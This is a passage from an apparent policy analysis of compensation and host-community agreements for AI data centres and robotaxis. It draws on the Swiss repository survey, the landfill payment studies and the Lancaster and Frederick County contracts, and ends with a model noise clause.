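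Finally, a robotaxi company can leave more cheaply than a landfill developer. In Wisconsin, an arbitration award binds a developer only if it goes ahead with the landfill, but by the time of the award it has usually paid for site studies that are useless anywhere else. A robotaxi company that lost an arbitration could send its cars to another city. Large cities could still demand strict terms because their markets are valuable, but a small city that wanted the service would have to ask for less. The procedure does not fit software such as a tenant-screening program, because its supplier usually needs no permit to which a state could attach a duty to negotiate.

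## Compensation and the charge of bribery

The siting law that failed in Massachusetts rested on the theory that neighbours will have no reason to fight a facility if the developer compensates them for whatever they would lose. O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983) worked out this theory in detail in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*. Two of them had worked for the state while it was developing the law, and the third sat on the council that the law created. Residents who receive such offers sometimes call them bribes, and in one Swiss survey an offer of money halved support for a nuclear waste repository.

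### The economic case

In the book's simplest example, one group gains 3 from a project, another loses 1 and everyone else is unaffected. If the winners pay the losers 1, the winners still gain 2 and nobody loses. Many economists would approve the project even without the payment, because the total gain exceeds the loss. O'Hare and colleagues argue that the payment must be made, mainly because of how people behave when it isn't.

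Neighbours who each stand to lose a lot will attend meetings and hire lawyers, while customers and shareholders who each stand to gain a little will not. Neighbours therefore oppose good projects as fiercely as bad ones, and officials learn to discount their complaints. Compensation gives neighbours less reason to object and something to negotiate for. It also turns their losses into a cost that the developer has to plan for. If the developer cannot cover those losses and still make a profit, the project was probably not worth building.

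The payment need not be cash. O'Hare and colleagues write a neighbour's expected net cost as

expected net cost = Σ(pᵢ × Cᵢ) − Σ(qⱼ × Bⱼ) − M

where pᵢ is the neighbour's estimate of the chance of suffering harm i, Cᵢ is the cost of that harm, qⱼ and Bⱼ are the chance and value of each benefit, and M is money received. Suppose a homeowner near a proposed data centre sees a 30% chance of losing $20,000 in resale value, expects noise that would take $3,000 to make up for, and sees a 50% chance of getting a park worth $1,000 to them. The expected net cost is $6,000 + $3,000 − $500, or $8,500.

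The developer could pay the homeowner $8,500 in cash, or pay $2,500 and guarantee the resale price. The homeowner values the guarantee at $6,000, but a developer that puts the chance of a loss at only 5% expects it to cost $1,000, which brings the cost of the second package to about $3,500. A guarantee works best when neighbours trust the facility but fear that future buyers will not.

Failing to compensate can also affect people who never live near a facility. In another of the book's examples, a family prefers a house worth 1 to one elsewhere worth 0.8. There is a 1% chance that a polluting plant will arrive near the better house and reduce its value to −10. The better house is still worth 0.89 on average, but a cautious family that dreads the plant's arrival as if it would reduce the value to −20 values the house at 0.79 and buys the worse one. If past neighbours had received compensation,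 the family could have bought the house it preferred.

O'Hare and colleagues thought the argument from fairness was weaker than the argument from efficiency, because the people who pay may be poorer than the people who receive. They also doubted that money would satisfy opponents who object on principle, since accepting it would look like selling the principle. *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, calls this approach "bartered consent" and lists the assumptions behind it. One is that people object mainly because the benefits and risks fall in different places. Another is that the parties can predict a facility's long-term effects well enough to price them beforehand. The first assumption does not fit someone who opposes a data centre because of what AI might do to jobs, and the second does not fit a robotaxi fleet that can double within a year.

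### What the money buys

Payments to a community can serve three purposes. Compensation makes up for a loss, so it should go to the people who suffer the loss and rise with its size. A share of the benefits gives residents part of the project's profits whether or not the project harms them. A payment for silence buys an end to objections, for example through a promise not to sue or testify.

In June 2026 the developer NorthPoint wrote to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, promising each what it called a $10,000 "grant", according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). The township's supervisors had rejected a data centre campus the previous November. eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026) reports that the full offer was a $165 million fund, of which $45 million would go to 4,500 households once the first building was in service.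 The rest would pay for a new police station, lower rubbish fees and other public benefits.

NorthPoint's cheques are a share of the benefits, because a household beside the site would get the same amount as one several miles away. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, called $10,000 "a drop in the bucket" compared with what his home could lose. For a house worth $300,000, that amount would cover a fall in value of just over 3%.

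Strictly, a bribe is a payment to someone for betraying a duty to others, as when a township supervisor sells a vote for $10,000. Residents have no duty to be neutral about their own street, and NorthPoint made its offer openly. The only reported condition is that the building opens, so a household that campaigned against it would apparently get the same cheque. But people also use the word "bribe" to make a reasonable complaint, that the money gives 4,500 households a motive to press their supervisors for approval without addressing anyone's concern about noise or pollution.

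Paying a community to stay silent does the most damage where it has no veto, because its objections may be its only influence. If a town takes money and stays away from the state's hearing, the regulator learns less about the project, and residents who wanted no deal lose their representative there. A payment agreement should therefore leave everyone free to testify, complain and publish what they know.

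### The Swiss survey

The best-known evidence against paying for acceptance comes from Wolfenschiessen, the proposed host of the Swiss repository that Nidwalden's voters later blocked. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents. They published the results with Reiner Eichenberger in *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996) and in a second paper in 1997.

Interviewers asked residents to imagine that experts had examined the site and the national parliament had decided to build there. They asked whether residents would accept the decision at a town meeting, then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the town. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year.

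Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), citing the 1997 paper, reports that acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when interviewers mentioned money, a net loss of about 80 people. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, a drop about half as large in percentage points. The commonly quoted figures are correct, but they come from the survey with the larger effect.

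Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall by crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens a motive that people already had. A resident can accept the repository out of duty to a country that has to put its waste somewhere, but an offer of money turns the request into a trade. Suppose a resident values the harm from the repository at 10 and the sense of duty at 12, and so accepts. If an offer of 5 reduces the sense of duty to 3, the two together are worth only 8 and the resident refuses. With duty at 3, a payment above 7 would restore acceptance, so a small payment can do worse than no payment or a large one.

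Other explanations are possible:

- *Holding out.* Residents may have refused because they hoped for more. Interviewers tested this by raising the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.
- *A signal of danger.* A generous offer may suggest that the developer knows of a serious risk. Few of the Swiss respondents said that they saw such a link, though people are not always aware of what influences them. Something similar may have happened in Hazle Township, where Ed Negra, a retired homeowner, said that the offer "works the opposite way", according to Herzlich (2026), in *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built*.
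- *Embarrassment.* Accepting money in front of an interviewer can look greedy. In the 1995 vote, when the town stood to receive compensation, most of Wolfenschiessen's voters said yes.

The 1995 vote is a good reason not to treat the survey as a forecast of what paid communities will do. The vote doesn't refute crowding out, because nobody knows how the town would have voted without the money and because two years of negotiation had changed the proposal.

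Crowding out also appears in other settings. Bolle cites a field experiment in Israeli kindergartens, where parents collected their children even later after the kindergartens began fining lateness, and a review of 128 studies that found the effect in several activities. These studies make the Swiss explanation more believable, but collecting a child late is very different from living above nuclear waste.

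### Surveys about data centres

Crowding out requires a sense of duty that money can weaken, and few Americans seem to feel a duty to host a data centre. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found that 65% opposed a data centre in their local area and fewer than one in five supported one. It asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate, paid to all residents, would change their minds.

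The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. If the answers are taken at face value, that payment would win over about half of the non-supporters and raise total support to nearly 60% at most. Hazle's offer goes to households, so it is smaller than it looks beside the $10,000 median. It comes to about $4,300 for each of the township's 10,460 residents.

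The Virginia survey could not have detected crowding out, because it mentioned no price to people who already supported a data centre. In Switzerland, the fall in support came from people who had been willing to accept the repository without payment. The survey's payments were also hypothetical, and someone who names $10,000 in a survey may still reject a real payment from a company they distrust.

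Distrust may matter more than the amount of compensation. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes the institute's randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. People appeared to judge the other three on their own merits, but to treat a data centre proposal as a question about the AI industry. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that data centres met more opposition than even nuclear plants, and attributes this opposition to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. If this is right, many opponents resemble the people of principle whom O'Hare and colleagues did not expect to win over with money.

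*Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes how developers are using cash and amenities such as lazy rivers to gain entry to communities. President Trump said in October that data centres should pay local people (Collins, *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*, 2026). By mid-November his proposed "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

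### The objection from poverty

Critics of compensation say that it exploits poor communities. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Poor communities need money more, so they will accept a harmful facility for less.
2. Developers looking for the cheapest agreement will therefore go to poor communities.
3. It is wrong for people to bear a heavier burden because they are poor, even if they agree to it.
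4. Therefore payment should not decide where facilities go.

The Virginia survey supports the first premise. The median price rose with household income, from $10,000 for people with less than $75,000 to $25,000 for those with $75,000 to $150,000 and $50,000 for those with more. But poorer communities in Wisconsin did not settle for less in their landfill agreements, and Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, found that even residents of ailing towns are sceptical of data centres. People bargaining as a community may hold out for more than they would accept individually.

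The second premise is true of a pure auction, which O'Hare and colleagues discuss but do not consider ready for use. Each town would state the compensation it wanted, and the facility would go wherever the total of compensation, building and operating costs was lowest. A developer choosing a data centre site also cares about power, land and water, which may matter far more than the difference in compensation between two towns.

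The third premise raises the main moral question. Defenders of payment reply that banning it would leave a poor town just as poor, with one fewer option. Critics can answer that a choice between a data centre and a failing school is not a free one, and that the state should fund the school. Both arguments have merit. In Hazle Township, where one in six residents lives below the poverty line, the developer's fund would build a police station, which residents might expect their taxes to provide.

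The charge of bribery is much weaker where a community cannot refuse. If a state has already approved a data centre in a poor county, compensation did not put it there, and withholding the money would only make the county worse off. The remaining danger is that the state will choose poor counties because they are cheap to compensate. A minimum payment based on the harm, with no discount for poverty, would reduce that danger. Home values cannot be the only measure of harm, because they are lower in poor places.

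### Risks that nobody should sell

Some critics argue that people have a right to protection from serious harm, and that no one should sell this right. The argument is most persuasive when one person sells another's safety. An adult may take a dangerous job for higher pay, but when a town's majority accepts money for dirtier air, it also sells the health of children, future residents and the neighbours who voted no.

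The usual reply is to set minimum safety standards that no payment can lower. The regulator would set limits on pollution, noise and danger to life, and the parties could bargain only about what remained, such as traffic or a spoiled view. Wisconsin's siting law works this way. For robotaxis, the standards might require vehicles to get out of the way of ambulances, while the parties could bargain over the fee for using a busy kerb.

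Minimum legal protections answer the charge of bribery only if they are strict enough. Generator noise can meet a legal limit and still keep people awake, and a legislature eager for investment may set a lax limit. Residents who don't trust the regulator will see any payment as money for giving up their safety, whatever protections the law requires.

### Money that misses the neighbours

Even a generous payment can go to the wrong people. The law professor Vicki Been pointed out in *Compensated Siting Proposals* (1994) that money paid to a local treasury may not reach the residents who live closest to a facility. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 voters, 300 neighbours each lost $5,000. If the developer paid the town $1.5 million to cover the neighbours' whole loss and the council spent it equally on everyone, each neighbour would get $150 worth of services and still be $4,850 worse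 off.

Northern Virginia may be a real example. *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres are helping to fund schools in the state. Yet *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* (Zhang and Siddiki) reports that people in northern Virginia, who have lived with data centres for years, are resisting new ones. The tax money is a real benefit, but it does not reduce generator noise.

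Paying neighbours directly would help, but somebody has to decide who counts as a neighbour. Residents of Sugarloaf Township, across the valley from Hazle, are fighting a high-voltage line that would probably supply the data centre, and they are not eligible for the $10,000. One of them, Erika Cook, may lose land to a transmission tower through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The law requires payment for land taken this way, but a neighbour who loses only the view may get nothing. O'Hare and colleagues wanted nuisance to be compensated in the same way as taken property.

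Direct payment also brings back the problem of crowding out, because residents in the Swiss survey were offered personal cheques. But every resident was offered the same amount, whatever their loss. A resale guarantee for the nearest homes looks less like a bribe, because it pays only when somebody has lost money. Tenants would need something else, such as soundproofing or help with moving.

### When payment helps

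Payment seems more likely to work once people accept that the facility is needed and safe. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 71% of Swiss respondents, and 64% in Nördlich Lägern, agreed that the host region should get a reward as long as it was not excessive. In the same survey, 86% wanted the waste problem solved as quickly as possible. Nagra, which wants to build the repository, commissioned the survey. Respondents said whether the region should get a reward, not whether money would change their minds, so their answers don't contradict the 1993 result. People can think a reward is fair and still dislike being asked to accept a repository in return for it.

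*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives some support to putting safety first. In its poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 57% wanted to keep out a local data centre when the question described one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the question added safety rules. The institute favours regulating AI, and the poll offered no money, so it shows only that rules can change opinions. The case for settling need and safety before discussing payment is therefore plausible, but no study cited here has tested that order directly.

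The evidence for paying in kind or through public projects is weaker. O'Hare and colleagues recommend replacing what a project destroys with something similar, and describe a company that overcame opposition to a dam in Wyoming by buying enough water rights to keep the river's flow unchanged at a refuge for whooping cranes. The offer worked because it removed the harm. Hazle's police station would not remove any of the data centre's harms, and the public part of NorthPoint's offer, about $120 million, had not ended the opposition by October.

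The evidence is strongest for a process that people see as fair, though most of it is correlational. *Host community attitudes towards solid waste landfill infrastructure* (Gallagher, Ferreira and Convery, 2008) surveyed one community that might get a landfill and another that already had one. Local authorities' efforts to consult residents consistently mattered to attitudes, even after the landfill had operated for several years. The paper describes earlier evidence on compensation as conflicting and advises authorities to consult thoroughly before pursuing compensation. Kunreuther and colleagues also found that trust was associated with success in 29 North American waste cases. It is encouraging that such different studies agree, but communities that already trust their officials may both rate the consultation more highly and object less.

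The effects of offering compensation too early may be hard to undo. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) presents a mathematical model of a society of altruists and egoists who all care about social approval. In the model, introducing a payment can reduce contributions to a public good. Withdrawing the payment does not restore the old norm and may reduce contributions further. If real communities behave this way, a developer that starts by offering money cannot repair the damage by withdrawing the offer and starting to consult.

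## Host-community agreements with AI companies

NorthPoint promised each household in Hazle Township $10,000, but a promise in a letter may be worth nothing if the company changes its mind. Whether residents could force the company to pay depends on which document the promise ends up in and who signs it.

### Four kinds of promise

| Type | Who signs | What the company gets | Who can enforce it |
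|---|---|---|---|
| Host-community agreement | The developer and the local government | Cooperation, services or settled rules | The local government, and residents only if the contract says so |
| Community benefits agreement | The developer and residents' groups | The groups' support, or an end to their opposition | The groups that signed |
| Development agreement | The developer and the government that controls its permits or taxes | A permit, a tax break or a freeze on new rules | The government, which may also be able to withhold what it gave |
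| Unilateral pledge | The company alone | Goodwill | Usually nobody |

People do not use these names consistently. The best-known data centre contract is the *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) of Lancaster, Pennsylvania. In the table's terms it is a host-community agreement, because the only parties are the city and three property owners. *Before Breaking Ground*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares ten data centre contracts and calls them all community benefits agreements, although most have other titles.

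Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* gives examples of the first two types from outside AI. Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280-megawatt solar farm. That is about $89,000 per megawatt, compared with the $2,000 that Michigan law requires, though part of Byron's money may replace taxes. In San Francisco, coalitions of residents won affordable housing and job training from the developer of a large project in Bayview-Hunters Point.

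A residents' group that signs a contract can sue to enforce it even if the council loses interest, but the group represents only its members.

A company's pledge is usually unenforceable because the company received nothing in exchange for it, although a court may make an exception for someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Some signed documents are hardly stronger. A memorandum between Pima County, Arizona, and a developer lists specific sums, but FAS found that these are projections and that the developer can pay them at its sole discretion.

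### What 104 landfills paid

Landfills provide the best evidence on what makes host payments larger. Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan (2004), in *Host Community Compensation and Municipal Solid Waste Landfills*, studied the 104 largest privately owned landfills in the United States. In 1997 they telephoned local officials, reached someone knowledgeable for 90 of the landfills, and asked what each landfill had paid its host city or county in 1996. They also estimated the dollar value of gifts such as parks and rubbish trucks, and spread the value of one-time gifts over several years.

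This produced 142 observations, because a landfill could pay its city and its county separately. The average payment was about $750,000, but 52% of the cities and counties received nothing and one received more than $20 million. Because so many payments were zero, the researchers used a Tobit model, a type of regression for amounts that cannot fall below zero. It estimates how the payment changes with one factor when the others stay the same. The published abstract gives only the direction of the effects, but an earlier working paper, Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan (2002), gives their size:

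| Factor | Share of observations | Difference in annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| Residents took part in the negotiations | 19% | +$440,000 |
| The landfill replaced an older one in the community | 19% | +$1.26 million |
| State law set a minimum payment | 6% | +$1.77 million |
| One of the three largest waste companies owned the landfill | 63% | +$234,000 |

The effect of experience makes sense, because a community that has already lived with a landfill knows what to ask for. The effect of a state minimum is surprisingly large, given that the minimum was only $1 per ton. For the average landfill in the study, at 2,214 tons a day, that is at most about $808,000 a year. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that communities also learn from a minimum that payment is normal and that they can ask for more.

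That estimate rests on only about nine observations, all from Georgia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. Payments in the South and Northeast were otherwise lower than in the Midwest, so the model may not separate the law's effect from the region's very well. Of the three community factors, residents' participation has the statistically weakest estimate. Well-organised communities may also be more likely to insist on joining the talks and to bargain well for other reasons. The study leaves out every community that turned a landfill away.

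Race and income made no clear difference in the main analysis, but a separate county analysis found that counties with more non-white residents received less. The result about state minimums is probably the most useful for a town that cannot refuse a data centre, because a legislature can set a minimum that doesn't depend on how well the town bargains.

### Lancaster's agreement, clause by clause

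Lancaster's agreement covers three data centre buildings with about 2 million square feet of floor space, on an eastern and a western site. These are the main terms of the city's November 2025 draft, from which the signed version may differ:

- *Payments.* The owners pay $10 million to a community foundation and $10 million to a city clean-energy fund. Columbia Law School counts another $250,000 for planning, but the draft deducts that sum from the first instalment. All of the money comes from the two eastern buildings, so the western one, with about half of the floor space, adds nothing to either fund. Apart from the planning money, the owners owe nothing until they have final permits and a construction loan and have started building.
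- *Water.* Each site may use up to 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. This is the clearest limit in the document, because a water meter can show whether the owner has kept to it.
- *Noise.* Sound from a site must not exceed the background level at nearby homes, which engineers measure before construction, using the quietest hour of the day and of the night. FAS and Columbia Law School both criticise the lack of a decibel figure, but these measurements will supply one.
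- *Power.* All electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources", which the owners can achieve by buying renewable-energy certificates from anywhere in the country. A ten-year supply contract satisfies this clause for the agreement's full 20 years. The energy clauses do not say how much power the buildings may use or protect residents from higher bills.
- *Jobs.* The owners expect to employ about 150 people at each site, but promise only "good faith efforts" to hire locally.
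- *Reporting.* The owners must present a report to the city council every April, but it has to cover only clean energy, not water or noise.
- *Remedies.* If an owner misses a payment, the city can draw on a $20 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay when the city presents the right documents. For other breaches the city must give notice, wait 30 to 60 days and go to court, which could order a site to stop operating.

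The noise clause is weaker than it looks. Doubling the energy of a sound adds about 3 decibels, so if the background is 45 decibels and the site alone produces 45, the total is about 48. After the post-construction test, the city can demand only one check every two years, and the owner carries it out. A neighbour who loses sleep in the month after a check may wait almost two years for the next one.

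That neighbour cannot sue under the agreement either, because only its signatories can enforce it. The three owners that signed with Lancaster are companies that each hold one property, and their liability is limited to their stake in it. CoreWeave, the AI computing company due to rent the first building, is not a party to the agreement and has made no promises to the city.

Residents had little chance to point out these gaps. Columbia Law School reports that a local group, Lancaster Stands Up, said it received the text only two days before the council voted. The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025) reports that Frank Arcoleo, one of the group's leaders, said officials had quietly classified the buildings as warehouses, which let them avoid scrutiny.

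### Cedar Rapids and Festus

Two other agreements in FAS's comparison involve more money but have fewer limits on what the data centre does:

| | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Festus, Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million | $18 million over the project's life | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station |
| Tax relief | None from the city | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million | 75–100% off the tax on equipment for 25 years |
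| Water | 20,000 gallons a day per site | No limit | Mostly left to a later plan |
| Noise | Background level before construction | No limit | 60 decibels at residential property lines |
| Power costs | Not covered | Not covered | Developer pays for any new energy infrastructure |
| Jobs | Good-faith efforts to hire locally | At least 15 employees per phase | Not covered |
| Reporting | Clean energy, every year | Jobs and wages, every year | Nothing regular |
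| Remedies | Letter of credit, court orders | Suspension, termination or a lawsuit after 60 days | Meeting, mediation, then a lawsuit |

Some of the missing terms may be in other documents. El Paso, for example, put its water terms in a separate agreement with the city's utility.

In Cedar Rapids, the developer pays $18 million into a community fund, about 3.4% of what the city expects to give back in tax. If the company would have come without the rebate, the city is giving up far more in tax than it receives through the fund. The city still gains if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because FAS puts the property tax at up to $1 billion before the rebate. Councils rarely know which is true when they sign. FAS recommends that governments grant tax relief only if they can reopen the terms after five years.

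FAS also concludes that none of the ten agreements contains binding job requirements, but its own comparison describes some. In Warrenton, Missouri, a developer that creates fewer than 70 jobs must make extra payments in place of taxes, and El Paso can reduce its tax rebate if employment falls short.

Few of the ten agreements do much for the closest neighbours. Festus is an exception, as its programme lets people within 1,000 feet of the site sell their homes. Committee members in the Town of Lysander (2026), New York, have suggested that a developer set aside 20% of the value of nearby homes to reimburse owners if prices fall. That would be $60,000 for a $300,000 house, six times what NorthPoint offered each household in Hazle Township.

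### The agreement that Frederick County rejected

FAS counts Frederick County, Maryland, among its ten signed agreements, but the county turned the deal down. Residents had sought a referendum on a 2,614-acre data-centre zone, but the state's Supreme Court blocked the vote. On September 1, 2026, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced an agreement with the developer Catellus. According to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026), Catellus would pay more than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects, build almost 20% less than the county had already approved, and eventually cut its drinking water use by 80%. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels where zoning allowed 70.

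In return, the county would have frozen its development rules for at least eight years and possibly 13, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026). Any new county rule that reduced what Catellus could build would automatically have put the county in breach.

The county took public comments until September 10, and four days later Fitzwater rejected the developer's application (Frederick Pulse, *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement*, 2026). An election was seven weeks away, and *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026) describes local leaders struggling with the industry's changing politics. It is hard to say whether the comments or the election mattered more. Unlike most people in Lancaster, the county's residents saw the terms while the county could still reject them.

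After the rejection, the county kept its power to write stricter rules but lost a promise to build less on land where data centres already had approval. Unless it can achieve the same reductions through regulation, people living near the site may end up with a larger and louder development.

### Secrecy, inexperience and breaches

Many communities never see a draft of the agreement. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that developers and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, and that FAS could get some contracts only by filing public-records requests. In DeKalb, Illinois, the contract makes building plans confidential and gives the company time to review and redact records that the public requests.

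A developer has a fair reason for secrecy while it is buying land, since sellers would raise their prices if they knew its plans. That reason disappears once it owns the site. Secrecy after signing also makes the contract harder to enforce, because residents cannot report a breach of a noise limit they do not know exists.

Local officials are often new to these negotiations. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports on a half-day workshop in Atlanta in November 2025 with local leaders, community members and experts on water, energy and planning. It found that Georgia's local governments have no standard playbook for negotiating with multibillion-dollar companies, and that many say they have limited capacity to judge a project's long-term demand for water and power. Developers file plans under generic company names, and some propose the same project in several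 municipalities at once to see which offers the quickest approval or the best incentives.

These findings reflect the views of the people who attended, and Rogers and colleagues did not survey local governments. But FAS heard similar things in interviews across several states. Even officials with years of data centre experience said they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the previous six months, and most relied on informal calls to other towns for advice. If experience helps as much as the landfill study suggests, a public library of signed contracts would be a cheap way to share it.

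No breach of a data centre host agreement seems to have become public so far. This is weak evidence that companies keep their promises, since most of the agreements are new and some of the buildings do not exist yet. A dispute about a different legal duty illustrates one problem with enforcement. In Vineland, New Jersey, journalists used a drone with a thermal camera to show that a data centre was running dozens of generators without permits, according to Simon (2026), in *New Jersey's largest data center accused of ‘violating federal law’*. A town that relied on the operator's own reports might not have found out.

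Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, allege that a low hum from a Microsoft data centre is a nuisance and lowers the value of their homes. Freedman (2026), in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*, reports that the hum is hard to measure. The usual decibel scale, dBA, gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a data centre can meet a dBA limit and still keep people awake.

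### Company pledges and robotaxis

Some AI companies have promised more in public than developers promise in contracts. In January 2026, Microsoft pledged to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and said it would not ask for cuts in local property taxes. In Cedar Rapids, a binding promise not to seek tax relief could have been worth far more than the community fund. But a town cannot sue Microsoft if its residents' bills go up. A town negotiating with a company could ask it to put its public pledges in the contract, which the company would have little reason to refuse if it meant them.

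No American city appears to have published a contract with a robotaxi operator that covers data sharing, emergency access and wheelchair service. Some may exist, but nobody seems to have searched for them as thoroughly as FAS searched for data centre contracts. An operator that voluntarily shares data or trains firefighters can stop at any time.

Airports have come closer to host-community agreements because robotaxi companies want to use their kerbs. In September 2025, San Francisco's city-owned airport gave Waymo a permit for a pilot in stages. The airport could set terms because it controls the land, even though the state regulates robotaxis on the city's streets. Those terms do not help fire crews elsewhere in the city.

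### Why a company with state approval would sign

A company that already has every permit it needs has no reason to promise to use less water unless it gets something in return. Lancaster's developers got an exemption from stricter zoning rules that the city was preparing for data centres, provided they submit plans for the western site within two years. They had seemed to need nothing more from the city, since its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that data centres were a permitted use, and demolition had started before the agreement existed. A developer that sees a 20% chance of new rules costing it $100 million would pay up to $20 million for such an exemption.

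Frederick County offered Catellus much the same trade. In both places the community's leverage came from its power to make rules in future, and it had to give up some of that power to use it. A county in West Virginia has no such power to trade once the state has certified a data centre, so it would need another source of leverage:

- *A legal duty.* The state can set a minimum payment or make the company negotiate. This is the most reliable source, because it does not depend on how well the town bargains.
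- *Land and services.* A data centre may need a town's water, sewers or roads. In Hood County, Texas, a water utility board's refusal to supply one project gave the county a reason to revoke its approval. However, a public utility may have a legal duty to serve any customer who pays.
- *Tax relief.* A town can offer a rebate in exchange for limits on noise or water, but it is paying for them with its own revenue. A town has less to offer where the state takes most of the tax, as West Virginia does.
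- *Delay.* If each month of delay costs a developer $3 million and an appeal would take eight months, avoiding the appeal is worth up to $24 million to it. The town must have a genuine objection, though, and must be able to afford the case. Hill County gave way to a developer's lawsuit within two weeks.
- *Reputation.* A company that wants to build in ten more towns has reason to treat the first one well, especially after voters rejected data centres in so many ballots in November 2026. This matters much less to a company that exists to own one building.

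A town may have none of these except reputation. It can still ask for an agreement, but it should expect the company to agree only to roughly what it was already willing to do.

### When a contract counts as regulation

A developer that regrets signing may argue that the contract was disguised regulation. If state law forbids a county to limit a data centre's noise by ordinance, the developer can say that the county cannot do so by contract either. The county's best answer is that the developer agreed freely and received something in return, but that answer is weak if the developer received only a permit the county already had a duty to issue. According to Columbia Law School, some states, including Texas, also restrict how local governments may use community benefits agreements.

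These agreements could also be challenged under the constitutional protection of property. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that money a government demands in exchange for a land-use permit must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Payment for a road that the developer's lorries will damage should pass this test. A general contribution is harder to defend. Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), for example, has a developer pay $14 million for purposes that include land preservation, parks and tax relief. That may be unobjectionable if the payment is voluntary, but it could be challenged if the permit depended on it. Lancaster's draft seems designed to avoid this problem, because it states that the agreement is unrelated to any past or future permit.

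Residents can also object that a council gives up powers it holds for the public when it agrees to exempt a project from future zoning rules. Courts in some states limit how far a council may do this. Maryland has a formal procedure for such agreements, which makes them legally safer.

These problems are smaller when a residents' group signs instead of the government, since the group has no regulatory power to abuse. A city can also contract more safely when it acts as a property owner, for example by leasing land or depots to a robotaxi company. It can then ask for wheelchair service as a term of the lease, as any landlord might, although a broadly worded state law could forbid this.

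### A model clause

The weaknesses in Lancaster's noise terms suggest what a stronger clause would contain. The figures here are only examples:

> *Night noise.* Between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., sound from the data centre must not average more than 45 dBA or 60 dBC over any hour at the four agreed points beside the nearest homes. An independent sound engineer, whom the town chooses and the owner pays, will measure it continuously and publish the results every morning. For each night above either limit, the owner owes $10,000, rising to $20,000 after the tenth such night in a year. The bank will pay this from the owner's $2 million letter of credit within ten days of receiving the engineer's certificate. Half will go to the town and half, in equal shares, to the households within 1,000 feet. The owner must restore the letter of credit to $2 million within 30 days. Payment does not give the owner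 permission to keep exceeding the limits. The town, or any resident within 1,000 feet, may ask a court to enforce this clause. The owner must make every later owner and tenant accept it.

The second limit uses the dBC scale, which gives more weight to low-pitched sound such as the hum in Mount Pleasant. The parties should measure background noise before choosing either limit, because a limit below the sound of a nearby road would be impossible to check.

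Automatic payment spares the town a lawsuit over each breach, which is why FAS's *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* recommends letters of credit. An owner that exceeded the noise limit on 100 nights in a year would pay $1.9 million, so it would have a reason to install quieter fans if they cost less than that. If they cost more, the owner might prefer to pay and keep exceeding the limit, so the clause also lets a court order it to stop. The payment should be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts often refuse to enforce a payment that amounts to a penalty.

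A developer will probably resist the residents' right to sue, fearing hundreds of separate cases. One compromise is to let residents sue only if the town has not acted within 60 days of a complaint. This still protects them from a council that has grown to depend on the data centre's taxes.

The same design could work for a robotaxi fleet. An agreement might give the company three minutes to move a stopped car out of an ambulance's way, and an independent auditor could check compliance using the fire department's dispatch records and the company's vehicle data.

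## A guaranteed say in the regulator's decision

A company has little reason to bargain with a town once it holds every permit it needs. If the law guarantees local people a role in the regulator's permit process, they can press for better terms while the company still needs approval. A public hearing rarely gives them that leverage, because officials can listen and change nothing. A local veto would, but preemption rules it out. Several arrangements give residents more influence than a hearing but less than a veto.

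### Between a hearing and a veto

| Arrangement | What local people get | What the regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to prepare | Ignore every reply |
| Party status | The right to file evidence, question witnesses and usually appeal | Prefer the company's evidence |
| Access to data | The company's own records | Interpret them differently |
| Intervenor funding | Money for experts and lawyers | Disagree with the experts |
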